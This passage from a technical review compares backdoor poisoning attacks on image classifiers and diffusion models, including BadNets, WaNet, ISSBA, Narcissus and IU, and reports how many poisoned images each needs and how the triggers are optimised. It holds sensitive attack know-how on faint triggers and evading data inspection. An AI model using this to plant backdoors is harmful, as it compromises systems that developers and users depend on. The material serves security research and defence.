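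Amplitude is a poor predictor of how easily a network learns such triggers. The BadNets patch and the WaNet warp have nearly equal L2 norms on Tiny-ImageNet, but they need different numbers of poisoned images.

### How a warp changes the pixels

A warp moves brightness values around instead of adding a pattern to them. If w(u) is a small displacement at position u, the new image is

x′(u) = x(u + w(u))

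Abad and colleagues describe how a WaNet attacker normalises a coarse grid of random displacements, enlarges it to the size of the image and clips its values. Enlarging the grid makes neighbouring pixels move by nearly the same amount, so objects bend slightly without breaking up.

A small warp changes a pixel by roughly the displacement times the local slope of the brightness, so clear sky hardly changes and edges change most. For example, a half-pixel shift can replace each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. In a row of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, this takes the middle pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, a change of +0.3. In a row with light and dark swapped (0.8, 0.8 and 0.2), the same warp takes the middle pixel from 0.8 to 0.5, a change of −0.3. Both kinds of edge are about equally common, so the changes average roughly zero over many images.

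The linear classifier in the toy model therefore could not learn a warp, because its weight on the trigger grows only if poisoned images change it in the same direction. A deeper network can learn the warp's side effects. Warping averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail, most strongly where the displacement is near half a pixel. The map of blurred and sharp regions is the same in every warped image, but the blur is visible only where a picture has fine detail, so each poisoned image shows only part of the map.

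### How an encoder hides a message

ISSBA uses an encoder network that takes an image and a string chosen by the attacker and returns a slightly altered image. The design comes from StegaStamp, a 2020 system for hiding links in photographs. The encoder is trained together with a decoder that learns to read the string back, while a penalty keeps the altered image close to the original. The encoder fits the alteration to each image, so the same string produces different pixel changes in a photograph of a truck than in one of a dog.

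The classifier only needs to detect some property that all the encoded images share and clean images lack. It doesn't have to decode the string. The decoder's success on new images is evidence that such a property exists and that a network can detect it. But the decoder had a much easier task, because every one of its training images was labeled with the full string. The classifier gets only a class label, on perhaps a few hundred poisoned images, while it is also learning to distinguish ordinary classes such as trucks and dogs.

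### Why a shared relation may need more examples than a shared pattern

The toy model can cover triggers that vary between images if each trigger is split into a part with L2 norm g that all triggered images share and a part with L2 norm h that is specific to the image. If the two parts are at right angles, the total amplitude a satisfies a² = g² + h². Only the shared part builds up in the classifier's weights, because the image-specific parts point in different directions and mostly cancel. Early in training, the trigger's effect on the score therefore grows as p·g²·t, compared with p·a²·t for a fixed pattern. If g² is a quarter of a², the attacker needs four times as many poisoned images as with a fixed pattern of the same L2 norm.

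Memorisation also increases the number of poisoned images that a sample-specific trigger needs. For the fixed pattern considered earlier, the classifier learned the trigger rather than memorising the k poisoned images when k·a² exceeded c², where a was the trigger's amplitude and c was the size of each image's private detail. A sample-specific trigger has a shared part of amplitude g and an individual part of amplitude h. The individual part is also private detail, so the condition becomes k·g² > c² + h². If a equals c and the shared part has a quarter of the trigger's squared amplitude, the attacker needs seven times as many images as with a fixed pattern.

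Networks learn warps even though a warp's g is close to zero in the raw pixels. What matters is g in the features that the network computes from the pixels, and training can change those features. A trigger is therefore easy to learn if the network already has filters that respond to it in the same way in every picture, or can easily build them. If this account is right, freezing most of a network should impair the learning of warps and hidden messages more than that of patches, and the ranking of triggers may change with the network and the dataset.

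### WaNet's noise images

WaNet's original training schedule warps and relabels 10% of the images, and applies the warp plus noise to another 20%, which keep their correct labels. Without these noise images, the network could treat any sign of warping, such as blur, as the trigger, and other distorted pictures would then set off the backdoor too. Adding them means that only about one in three warped images carries the target label. A classifier that detected only blur could do no better than give the target a probability of about one third on those images, which is too little to override a clear picture of a truck. The network therefore has to learn the difference between the attacker's warp and the same warp with noise, which is a fainter signal.

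The noise images make the backdoor more precise but harder to learn. They also raise the poison rate, which here counts every image the attacker alters, including those with correct labels. By this definition, WaNet's original schedule has a poison rate of 30%. An attacker who controls training can apply this schedule without the developer seeing the altered images, but in a data-only attack, the developer receives all of them in the dataset.

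### The 2023 comparison with mostly frozen networks

In 2023, Abad and colleagues compared BadNets, SSBA and WaNet on four networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-152, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They adapted each to a new dataset by transfer learning, which keeps most of the trained weights. In the first three networks, they froze everything except the last layer and the batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers. They trained for 20 epochs at four poison rates between 0.5% and 2%, enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels, and ran every experiment five times. The attacks were dirty-label and data-only.

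At a 2% poison rate, the best ASR was 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. This order is what we would expect if more visible triggers are easier to learn. Abad and colleagues suggest that the subtle attacks may not be practical for an attacker who can poison only a little of the data.

WaNet's ASR of 12% probably means that the model learned no backdoor. Abad and colleagues measure the ASR on a test set in which every image carries the trigger, including images of the target class. Counting those images would explain why failed attacks in their experiments usually had an ASR of around 10% on ten-class datasets and around 0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. If the 12% comes from CIFAR-10, it corresponds to about 2% on the definition used here, and WaNet's 59% corresponds to about 54%.

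The comparison also favoured the patch because Abad and colleagues tried 45 versions of the BadNets patch on each colour dataset, combining three sizes, five positions and three colours, and the 99% is the best result. SSBA and WaNet had no comparable search. Many of the patches did badly. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a 1% poison rate, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width (about 8 to 10 pixels). Small black and white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images failed on every network except AlexNet. Visible triggers can therefore be hard to learn too, and in these experiments patch size mattered more than poison rate.

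The frozen layers affect how all of these results should be interpreted. When Abad and colleagues left only AlexNet's last layer free to change, even the BadNets patch had an ASR of nearly 0%. The ASR began to rise once they unfroze all the fully connected layers, and they conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the developer trains from scratch. Freezing layers probably hinders a warp even more. The frozen filters come from a network that learned to recognise objects regardless of their exact outline, so they may respond very little to a slight bend, and the last layer can only recombine their responses.

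The backdoors that SSBA and WaNet did plant were also fragile. Retraining for a tenth of the original number of epochs, without removing any neurons, sharply reduced the ASR of both. This fits the idea that the frozen networks had learned the subtle triggers only weakly, though Abad and colleagues did not repeat the test on networks trained from scratch.

### WaNet from poisoned data alone

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested WaNet with a more restricted attacker, who can change the training set but not the training procedure. They placed fewer restrictions on the network, a ResNet-18 whose layers all learn from the poisoned data. The table below gives the ASR of each attack before any defence, at a poison rate of 5%.

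| Dataset | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Subset of ImageNet | 90.5% | 95.6% | 96.2% |

WaNet can therefore work without control of training, which settles part of the disagreement over how to classify it. But its original settings failed on the larger ImageNet photographs, and Huang and colleagues had to search for others. An attacker who controls only the data would have to run that search on a stand-in network, and the settings found might not work on the developer's network. The search may also lead to a stronger warp, which is easier to see, so WaNet's ASR on ImageNet doesn't show that the warp was both effective and as subtle as in the original attack.

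These results don't contradict the 59% from the frozen networks. A poison rate of 5% puts 2,500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 at 2%, and a rate that high hides differences between triggers, as it did for BadNets and Blend on Imagenette. Neither study trained a whole network on WaNet at a low poison rate, where a difference in how easily triggers are learned would be easiest to see.

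### The poison rates that benchmarks use

Researchers who test defences need attacks that work, so the poisoning rates they choose give a rough idea of how much poisoning each attack requires. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that rejects triggered inputs at test time. The table gives its settings for the attacks that poison CIFAR-10 training images, with the number of altered images out of 50,000.

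| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned with the target label | Altered but correctly labelled | Images altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 × 3 patch | 0.3% | none | 150 |
| Blend | overlay at 20% opacity | 0.3% | none | 150 |
| Trojan | 8 × 8 patch | 0.3% | none | 150 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | four corner patches on distorted images | 0.3% | none | 150 |
| Dynamic | a different pattern for each image | 0.3% | none | 150 |
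| SIG (clean-label) | faint signal over the whole image | 2% | none | 1,000 |
| ISSBA | hidden message | 2% | none | 1,000 |
| WaNet | warp | 5% | 10% | 7,500 |
| BppAttack | fewer colour levels | 20% | 20% | 20,000 |

The poisoning rates are not equally strong evidence of how much poisoning each attack needs. Xie and colleagues raised the rate for SIG and ISSBA to 2% to get a considerable ASR, and for ISSBA a stable one, which suggests that lower rates did not work reliably. They used the recommended configurations for WaNet and BppAttack, so 5% and 20% are not minimums. BppAttack also relies on poisoning during training, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about anyone inspecting the dataset.

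SIG's poisoning rate probably has more to do with its labels than its faintness. Its poisoned images all belong to the target class, so 1,000 of them make up a fifth of that class, and the network can classify them without the trigger. Dynamic uses a generator network to draw a new pattern for each image, yet Xie and colleagues used it at the same 0.3% poisoning rate as BadNets. A trigger that varies from image to image doesn't necessarily need a high poisoning rate if its patterns are bold or share features.

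A subtle trigger that needs a high poison rate may expose the attacker through the labels. A reviewer who draws 500 CIFAR-10 images at random from a set with these settings would see 1.5 poisoned images on average under BadNets, 10 under ISSBA and 25 under WaNet. Even if the reviewer can't see the warp, most of those 25 images would be trucks, dogs and so on with the wrong label. (A later section covers how well people spot the warp itself.)

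### Does every added goal weaken the signal?

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) give a general reason to expect the pattern in the last table. They distinguish strength, meaning that few poisoned examples suffice, from stealth and from functionality, such as triggers that move or backdoors with several possible outputs. Each added goal constrains the attacker, which reduces the signal available for the model to learn, so the attacker must poison more data. On this view, a sample-specific trigger requires more poisoned data because the model has to learn the rule that generates the triggers.

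They back this with a table of the poison rates that papers reported. For attacks on image models, the rates run from 0.05% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack, through 1% for Refool, which uses reflections, to 10% for a sample-specific attack and 33% for an attack with physical objects. The table is weak evidence because it mostly reflects the habits of researchers, who often picked a comfortably high rate and did not look for the lowest one that works. For example, it gives BadNets 10%, the same as the sample-specific attack, although BadNets works in some setups with 0.15% or less of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

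Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a *resistance point*, the poison rate at which the backdoor's accuracy on triggered images is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and compared a large noise patch, designed to be as easy to learn as possible, with strengthened versions of harder attacks.

| Backdoor | Added goal | Resistance point | Images out of 50,000 |
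|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch over 5% of the image | none | 0.006% | 3 |
| Narcissus, up to 32 levels out of 255 | labels look right | 0.018% | 9 |
| Two target labels, depending on the true class | more complex output | 0.053% | 27 |
| One altered pixel | very small trigger | 0.194% | 97 |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | varying trigger | 0.256% | 128 |

Each added goal raised the number of images needed, by factors between 3 and 43. The single-pixel trigger changes 3 of the image's 3,072 values, while the noise patch changes about 154, roughly 50 times as many. The single pixel needed 32 times as many images as the noise patch. This is fairly close to the toy model, in which the number of images needed rises with the inverse of the squared amplitude, though the comparison ignores how much each value changed.

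The last two rows are the most relevant to warps and hidden messages. A pattern that moves and changes size needed more poisoned images than a single fixed pixel, although the pixel is the trigger that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov class as imperceptible. Variation between images seems to have raised the number of poisoned images needed more than small size did. However, they did not measure a resistance point for ISSBA or WaNet, so their claim that sample-specific triggers are harder to learn rests on the argument and the reported 10%.

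The developer's choices shift all these numbers. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for training settings that resist backdoors, the single pixel's resistance point rose from 0.194% to 0.588%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. That threefold change is similar in size to some of the differences between triggers, which is one reason not to compare rates across papers with different training recipes.

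### Tiny-ImageNet reverses the ranking

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied decoy shortcuts, avoided that problem by testing several triggers under one recipe in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*. The paper is about how an attacker might choose which images to poison, which a later section covers, but its baseline, in which the attacker chooses the images at random, allows a direct comparison of triggers. The attacker controls only the data, a ResNet-34 trains on it for 100 epochs, and the figures are average ASRs over three runs.

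| Attack | CIFAR-10, 0.216% | CIFAR-10, 0.864% | Tiny-ImageNet, 0.199% | Tiny-ImageNet, 0.995% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 62.6% | 89.2% | 4.9% | 60.5% |
| Trojan, optimised watermark | 80.0% | 98.3% | 6.8% | 80.7% |
| Blend overlay | 50.7% | 89.5% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| SSBA hidden message | 2.1% | 60.4% | 34.3% | 85.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the idea that subtle triggers are harder to learn, since SSBA is far behind the others at both rates. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, SSBA beats the BadNets patch at every rate that Zhu and colleagues tested. They describe SSBA as sample-specific and list BadNets and Blend among the visible triggers, so this result is stronger evidence against ranking triggers by visibility than the gap between Blend (67%) and BadNets (5%), which compares a spread-out visible trigger with a compact one.

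BadNets, which uses a visible patch, needed fewer poisoned images than SSBA on CIFAR-10 but more on Tiny-ImageNet, mainly because the number BadNets needed rose. SSBA reached an ASR of about 60% with 432 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 398 on Tiny-ImageNet. BadNets passed 60% with 108 images on CIFAR-10 but needed 995 on Tiny-ImageNet, about nine times as many.

Image size may explain much of this. A trigger that covers the whole picture grows with it, and the L2 norm of Blend is about twice as large on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. A patch with a fixed number of pixels covers a smaller share of a larger picture. Its position may also matter. Abad and colleagues found in transfer-learning experiments that patches near the corners of Tiny-ImageNet pictures mostly had an ASR of around 0%, while patches in the middle worked. They suggest that this is because the objects in Tiny-ImageNet are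 not always centred. Separating these explanations would require testing patches of several sizes and positions under the same recipe as SSBA.

At low poisoning rates, the ranking can also depend on the ASR the attacker wants. With 54 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Blend had an ASR of 23.7% and BadNets 1.7%. With 108 images BadNets was ahead, and with 432 they were level. The patch's ASR rises sharply after something close to a threshold, while the overlay's rises gradually. On this evidence, the overlay is the better choice for an attacker who would settle for 20%, and the patch for one who wants 60%.

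Zhu and colleagues also changed what the backdoor does while keeping the trigger the same. In an "all-to-all" attack each class has its own target, so the network should classify a triggered picture from class 3 as class 4, and so on. With 0.216% of images poisoned, BadNets succeeded only 0.9% of the time, against 62.6% with a single target. Each of the ten rules had roughly a tenth of the poisoned images, and the network had to combine the patch with the content of the picture. This supports Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument about added goals. Since the patch was equally visible in both attacks, it also shows that an added goal can make a backdoor harder to learn for reasons unrelated to visibility.

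### How far visibility predicts learnability

The number of poisoned images an invisible trigger needs, relative to a visible patch, varies too much between datasets to be described by a single ratio. In the tables of Zhu and colleagues, SSBA needs about 4 times as many poisoned images as BadNets to reach an ASR of 60% on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.4 times as many to reach 60% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, SSBA needs about twice as many to reach 43%, with the BadNets figure estimated between two measured rates.

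On CIFAR-10, a trigger family's visibility roughly predicts how much poisoned data it needs. SSBA needs more than a patch in the tables of Zhu and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues also had to give it a higher poisoning rate. But invisible triggers usually differ from patches in other ways. They vary from image to image and cover the whole picture, and some come with noise images. The moving pattern in *Mithridates* is evidence that variation alone can increase the poisoned data needed, though Dynamic's low rate in the BaDExpert settings is evidence that it doesn't always do so. A more important factor seems to be how much the triggers have in common in the features that the particular network can compute.

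The 2026 results of Tajalli and colleagues on BppAttack also support this. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the network, although the trigger was equally visible to a person in every case. The studies compared here include no similar low-rate measurement of WaNet on fully trained networks, so its disadvantage relative to a patch is less certain than the 99% and 59% from the frozen networks suggest.

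A defender can't assume that a hidden trigger comes with thousands of poisoned images. The WaNet and BppAttack settings on CIFAR-10 do involve that many, but SSBA passed a 60% attack success rate on Tiny-ImageNet with 398 poisoned images out of 100,000. A defender who inspected 500 images drawn at random from that set would see two poisoned ones on average.

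## Triggers that are faint to people but distinct to the model

If a trigger's ease of learning depends mostly on what the features a network computes for triggered images have in common, an attacker could look for a trigger that changes every pixel very little but still produces distinctive features. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that such triggers exist under certain conditions. Attacks that search for them by optimisation have reached high attack success rates with few poisoned images. In most experiments that vary the strength of an optimised trigger, however, the fainter version still has the lower success rate.

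### When a small shift is enough

Wang and colleagues consider a model trained on n examples to tell two classes apart. The attacker picks a share p of the examples at random, adds the same shift to each, and labels them as the target class. This shift is the trigger, and its L2 norm is the amplitude a. An attack counts as successful only if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast with more data as the error of a model trained on clean data. This is a stricter standard than an ASR of 90%.

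Let T be the probability that a clean example lies more than a/4 from the mean of its class, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this probability larger. Let E be the model's error on the poisoned mixture it was learning from. The bounds are

error on triggered inputs ≤ E/p + C · (T/p)^α

error on clean inputs ≤ E/(1 − p) + C · (T/(1 − p))^α

C and α depend on the measure of error, and both equal 1 if the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability. The bounds hold if a ≥ 4·D·cos θ, where D is the distance between the two class means and θ is the angle between the trigger and the line from the target class's mean to the other mean. Every trigger meets this condition when θ is 90° or more.

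E usually shrinks as n grows, but T stays the same, so with enough data T determines whether the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues also prove that if clean examples of the non-target class are common at the trigger's distance from their mean, the error stays above a certain level however much data the learner has. This is because triggered examples then land among clean examples with a different label, and no learner can tell them apart.

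For Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes, T falls roughly as exp(−a²/(32σ²)), where σ² is the variance of the clean data along the trigger. Suppose the error of a clean model falls as n^(−γ). T falls at least as fast if

a² ≥ 32·γ·σ²·ln n

and the proof also shows that the attack fails if a² stays below about 2·γ·σ²·ln n. The trigger's length therefore has to grow like the square root of ln n. This growth is slow: a developer who goes from 50,000 to 5 million examples forces the attacker to lengthen the trigger by only about 19%. The two constants differ by a factor of 16, so the theorem gives the rate of growth but not the length an attacker needs on a particular dataset.

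Both thresholds are proportional to σ², so a shift of a given length works best in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary in some direction, T is zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that any shift in that direction succeeds, however small. They argue that image data often come close to this case because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that this explains why hidden-message triggers such as ISSBA work.

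### An example in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theory with two Gaussian classes in the plane. The target class has mean (3, 0) and the other class has mean (−3, 0). Both have variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. A vertical trigger makes an angle of 90° with the line between the means, and a horizontal trigger pointing toward the target class makes an angle of 180°. Both triggers satisfy the condition on the angle.

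For a trigger of length 5, T is the probability that a clean point lies more than 1.25 from its class mean. The vertical standard deviation is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so 1.25 is 1.77 standard deviations and T is about 0.08. The horizontal standard deviation is √3 ≈ 1.73, so 1.25 is only 0.72 standard deviations and T is about 0.47. The same calculation for the other lengths in the experiment gives:

| Trigger length | T, vertical trigger (90°) | T, horizontal trigger (180°) |
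|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

A horizontal trigger would need a length of about 12.2 to bring T down to 0.08.

The attacker poisons 20% of the points, so with absolute error the bound on triggered inputs includes the term T/0.2, which is 0.39 for the vertical trigger of length 5 and 2.35 for the horizontal one. An absolute error between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound for the horizontal trigger is uninformative.

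In the simulation, which Wang and colleagues repeated 20 times, the error on triggered points varied a lot with the angle and was smallest at 90°, as the theory predicts. The error on clean points varied much less, but was higher at small angles, where the trigger moves points of the target class toward the other class.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume a fixed poison rate p, but real attackers want a very low one. Both terms of the bound on triggered inputs have p in the denominator, so the bound weakens as p falls. With absolute error, it can be informative only if T is smaller than p. For Gaussian data, this requires a trigger about 5 standard deviations long at a poison rate of 20%, and about 13 at 0.15%. Shorter triggers may still work at 0.15%, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

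The theorems also do little to describe how gradient training proceeds. In the toy model described earlier, clean data do not vary in the trigger's direction, so by the theorems any trigger amplitude should succeed. Yet the number of training steps needed grows without limit as the amplitude shrinks. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues assume that the learner's error on the poisoned data falls as fast as a clean model's error would. This may hold for any fixed amplitude once there is enough data. But the kernel smoother in their simulation, for example, can separate triggered from clean points only when the neighbourhood it averages over is narrower than the trigger is long, so a very small trigger can require a very large dataset.

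Training results on the MNIST digits differ from the theory. The images' corners are almost always black, so a patch there comes close to the theory's case of no variation, but a brighter patch still worked better in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The theorems also do not cover measures of visibility other than the L2 norm. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the directions in which photographs vary least tend to be fine, grainy textures. Grain on a clear sky can be easy to see, while a slight change in overall brightness with the same L2 norm would go unnoticed. The best trigger for a given L2 norm may therefore be far from the least visible one.

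Wang and colleagues compared real attacks on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much each attack changes the data in each dimension, relative to the standard deviation in that dimension. WaNet and two adaptive attacks made larger relative changes than BadNets in the low-variance dimensions. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the theory, but it shows only where the changes fall. In the 2023 comparison on mostly frozen networks, WaNet had a much lower ASR than the BadNets patch.

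### Triggers that partly work before any poisoning

The horizontal trigger in the two-dimensional example does poorly by the bound, but it has an advantage that the bound does not account for. It shifts points by 5 toward the target class, which moves the mean of the other class from −3 to 2. The ideal clean classifier has its boundary at 0, so it already assigns about 88% of the shifted points to the target. An input change that makes a clean model err in this way is called an adversarial perturbation. If the attacker uses one as the trigger, poisoning only has to strengthen a response that the model already has.

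Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) built a clean-label attack on this idea in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*. They trained a generator network to produce a different trigger for each image and capped the largest pixel change. On images of the target class, the generator learns to hide the natural content from a classifier, much as Turner and colleagues' distortions do. On images of other classes, it learns to push the classifier toward the target. A penalty based on LPIPS limits how visible the change is.

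The experiment used Imagenette, which has ten classes of about 1,000 training photographs each. The victim started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for one epoch. Poisoned images made up 5% of the training set, or about half the images of the target class. The table gives the triggers' attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model and on the poisoned one.

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model |
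|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 41.6% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 42.9% | 89.3% |
| 25 | 45.7% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 41.4% | 99.0% |

Poisoning added 13 percentage points at a limit of 10 levels and 58 points at a limit of 30. The clean model's response hardly changed between 15 and 30 levels, so the gain over that range came from the poisoned model learning the trigger better. Luo and colleagues describe a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness.

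The strongest triggers aren't especially faint, either. With a limit of 30 levels, the poisoned images had a PSNR of 19.5 decibels, compared with about 21 for the visible Blend overlay on CIFAR-10. Optimisation still helped a great deal. Random noise over the whole image had an ASR of 41.3%, even with a larger limit of 40 levels and a PSNR of 16.6. Turner and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 15.0%.

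The attacker needs a lot of information for this attack. Luo and colleagues trained the generator against the same pretrained network that the victim later fine-tuned, using 931 images of the target class and 103 of every other class. A developer who trains from scratch or starts from a different network may be harder to attack.

### Narcissus and its later tests

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) studies how well a clean-label attack can work when the attacker knows much less. The attacker can supply some data to the developer and has representative examples of the target class. The attacker also knows the general task, such as face recognition, and can collect related public images, but doesn't know the other classes. In the experiments, the public images came from different datasets and shared no classes with the training data.

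The attacker uses these images to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the developer's network, and then uses the surrogate to find a pattern that points toward the inside of the target class. Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed so much poison because their triggers were unrelated to the target class. They found that using such a trigger on otherwise unmodified images required poisoning a very large share of the target class, for example 70% on CIFAR-10.

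One clean-label attack was reported to be effective with poisoned images making up 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class, which would be 25 images on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, 0.05% of the training set is 50 images, or a tenth of the target class, and the attack success rate was 85.8%. Earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.7% at the same poisoning rate, even with knowledge of all the training data.

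Later tests found lower success. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a paper on choosing which images to poison, reports a mean ASR of 56.2% for unmodified Narcissus against a ResNet-18. The ASR was 13.1% when the attacker poisoned images that are easy to classify and 89.7% with hard ones (discussed in a later section). *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) limited the trigger to 16 levels out of 255 in both training and testing, and reports an ASR of 50% for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, about 20 times the share in the original headline result. The paper attributes the lower ASR to Narcissus needing a larger disturbance than the limit allowed.

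The results come from different datasets and settings, so they do not measure a decline in the attack itself, but they suggest that the original paper's very low poison rate depended partly on a stronger trigger. *Mithridates*, where Narcissus reached halfway to full strength with only nine images, allowed changes of up to 32 levels.

A trigger that resembles the target class may also be hard to remove without harming the model. Zeng and colleagues found that their trigger's features were as persistent as the class's natural features, so attempts to remove it reduced clean accuracy first. *SAGE* (2026) reports a consistent result for a defence that cleans the training data by comparing it with verified examples. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defence reduced the ASR of Narcissus to 13.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.5 points for three other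 clean-label attacks.

The Narcissus trigger may be more noticeable than its pixel limit suggests. The plain version contains many high-frequency artefacts (fine, rapidly changing patterns), and Zeng and colleagues found that a simple defence based on image frequencies could detect it. They avoided this by restricting the trigger to low frequencies. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the Narcissus trigger it tested as low-frequency, so the name may not refer to the same pattern in every paper.

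### How much depends on the surrogate

An optimised trigger works on the developer's network only if that network responds to it much as the surrogate does. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested attacks in which the attacker can reach only part of the training data. One of their triggers was a universal adversarial perturbation, a single optimised pattern added to every image. It did relatively well at low poison rates, which they attribute to the surrogate having been trained on the entire training set.

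Even with this surrogate, the ASR dropped when the attacker could poison images from only a few classes or from a different source. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to entanglement, meaning that the network uses both the natural content and the trigger to classify the poisoned images, so it relies less on the trigger when the test images have different content.

Li and colleagues then replaced the surrogate with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text descriptions. An attacker who knows only the class names can use CLIP as a classifier. The researchers used it to optimise triggers and to hide the natural content of poisoned images with noise of at most 8 levels out of 255. In some settings, the ASR was more than double that of existing attacks. Access to the developer's data therefore matters less when a good public model covers the same subject, though a specialised dataset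 with unusual classes would probably be harder to attack this way.

### Coordinated triggers for a thousand classes

Most attacks have one target class. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a universal attack with a separate faint trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In this dirty-label, data-only attack, the attacker can change any training image and label but doesn't know the developer's network, and optimises the triggers on a public ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

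The attack uses a graph network to produce all the triggers together. The network passes information along links between similar classes, so these classes get triggers with related effects. Poisoned images for one class can then help the model learn the triggers of similar classes. The table compares the attack with Univ, an earlier universal attack with a visible overlay. Both were tested on a ResNet-18.

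| Poison rate | Poisoned images per class | Univ | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.3% at a poison rate of 0.16%, but the tables give 72.0% at that rate and 91.3% at 0.62%. Even the lower figure is striking, because the attack needed only two poisoned images per class and the faint triggers beat the visible overlay. A reviewer who drew 500 training images at random would see 0.8 poisoned ones on average, though each would have a wrong label.

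Lin and colleagues also varied how faint the triggers were by setting a minimum PSNR. The next table gives the ASR at a 0.62% poison rate, with and without links between the classes.

| Minimum PSNR (decibels) | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

Raising the PSNR from 26 to 34 decibels reduces the trigger's L2 norm by a factor of about 2.5. This made the attack fail without links, but lowered the ASR by only 11 percentage points with them. The ASR was near its ceiling at this poison rate, so a fainter trigger may well lower it more with two images per class.

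The triggers also look fainter by PSNR than by other measures. With a minimum PSNR of 26 decibels, IU had an SSIM of 0.69 and an LPIPS of 0.41, both worse than the visible overlay's 0.82 and 0.30, although the overlay's PSNR was only 19.3. IU beat the overlay on all three measures only when the minimum was 30 decibels or higher. Lin and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible based on these measures and enlarged pictures, but they did not test how often people spot them.

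The gain from coordination depends on the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 23.3% at a poison rate of 0.16%, even though each class had eight poisoned images, four times as many as on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10's ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. On ImageNet, the triggers transferred well from the ResNet-18 surrogate to a ResNet-50, with an ASR of 79.4% at the lowest rate. On a vision transformer, the ASR was only 5.1% at that rate, but 75.4% at a rate of 0.62%. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network therefore needs considerably more poison.

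### Fewer poisoned images and fewer epochs in image generators

In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) optimised triggers for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise, the backdoored model produces an image the attacker has chosen, such as a hat. The ASR here is the share of generated images that closely match the chosen image.

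In this training-control attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download. To find the trigger, the attacker needs the victim model or a similar diffusion model. The attacker searches for a small change to the noise that already moves the clean model's output toward the chosen picture, so that fine-tuning has to change the model less. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with those of VillanDiffusion, which uses a visible stop sign as its trigger, and UIBDiffusion, which uses a faint trigger optimised on an image classifier.

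| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion (visible) | UIBDiffusion (faint) | TooBad (faint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

The two older attacks show the usual trade-off, since the faint trigger does worse than the stop sign at poison rates of 5% and 10%. TooBad also uses a faint trigger but does better than both. At a 5% poison rate, it reached nearly 100% ASR within three to five epochs, whereas the older attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs at 10%. This suggests that the choice of trigger can change the number of epochs needed by about a factor of ten. Searching for the trigger took about five minutes, compared with about two hours for 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

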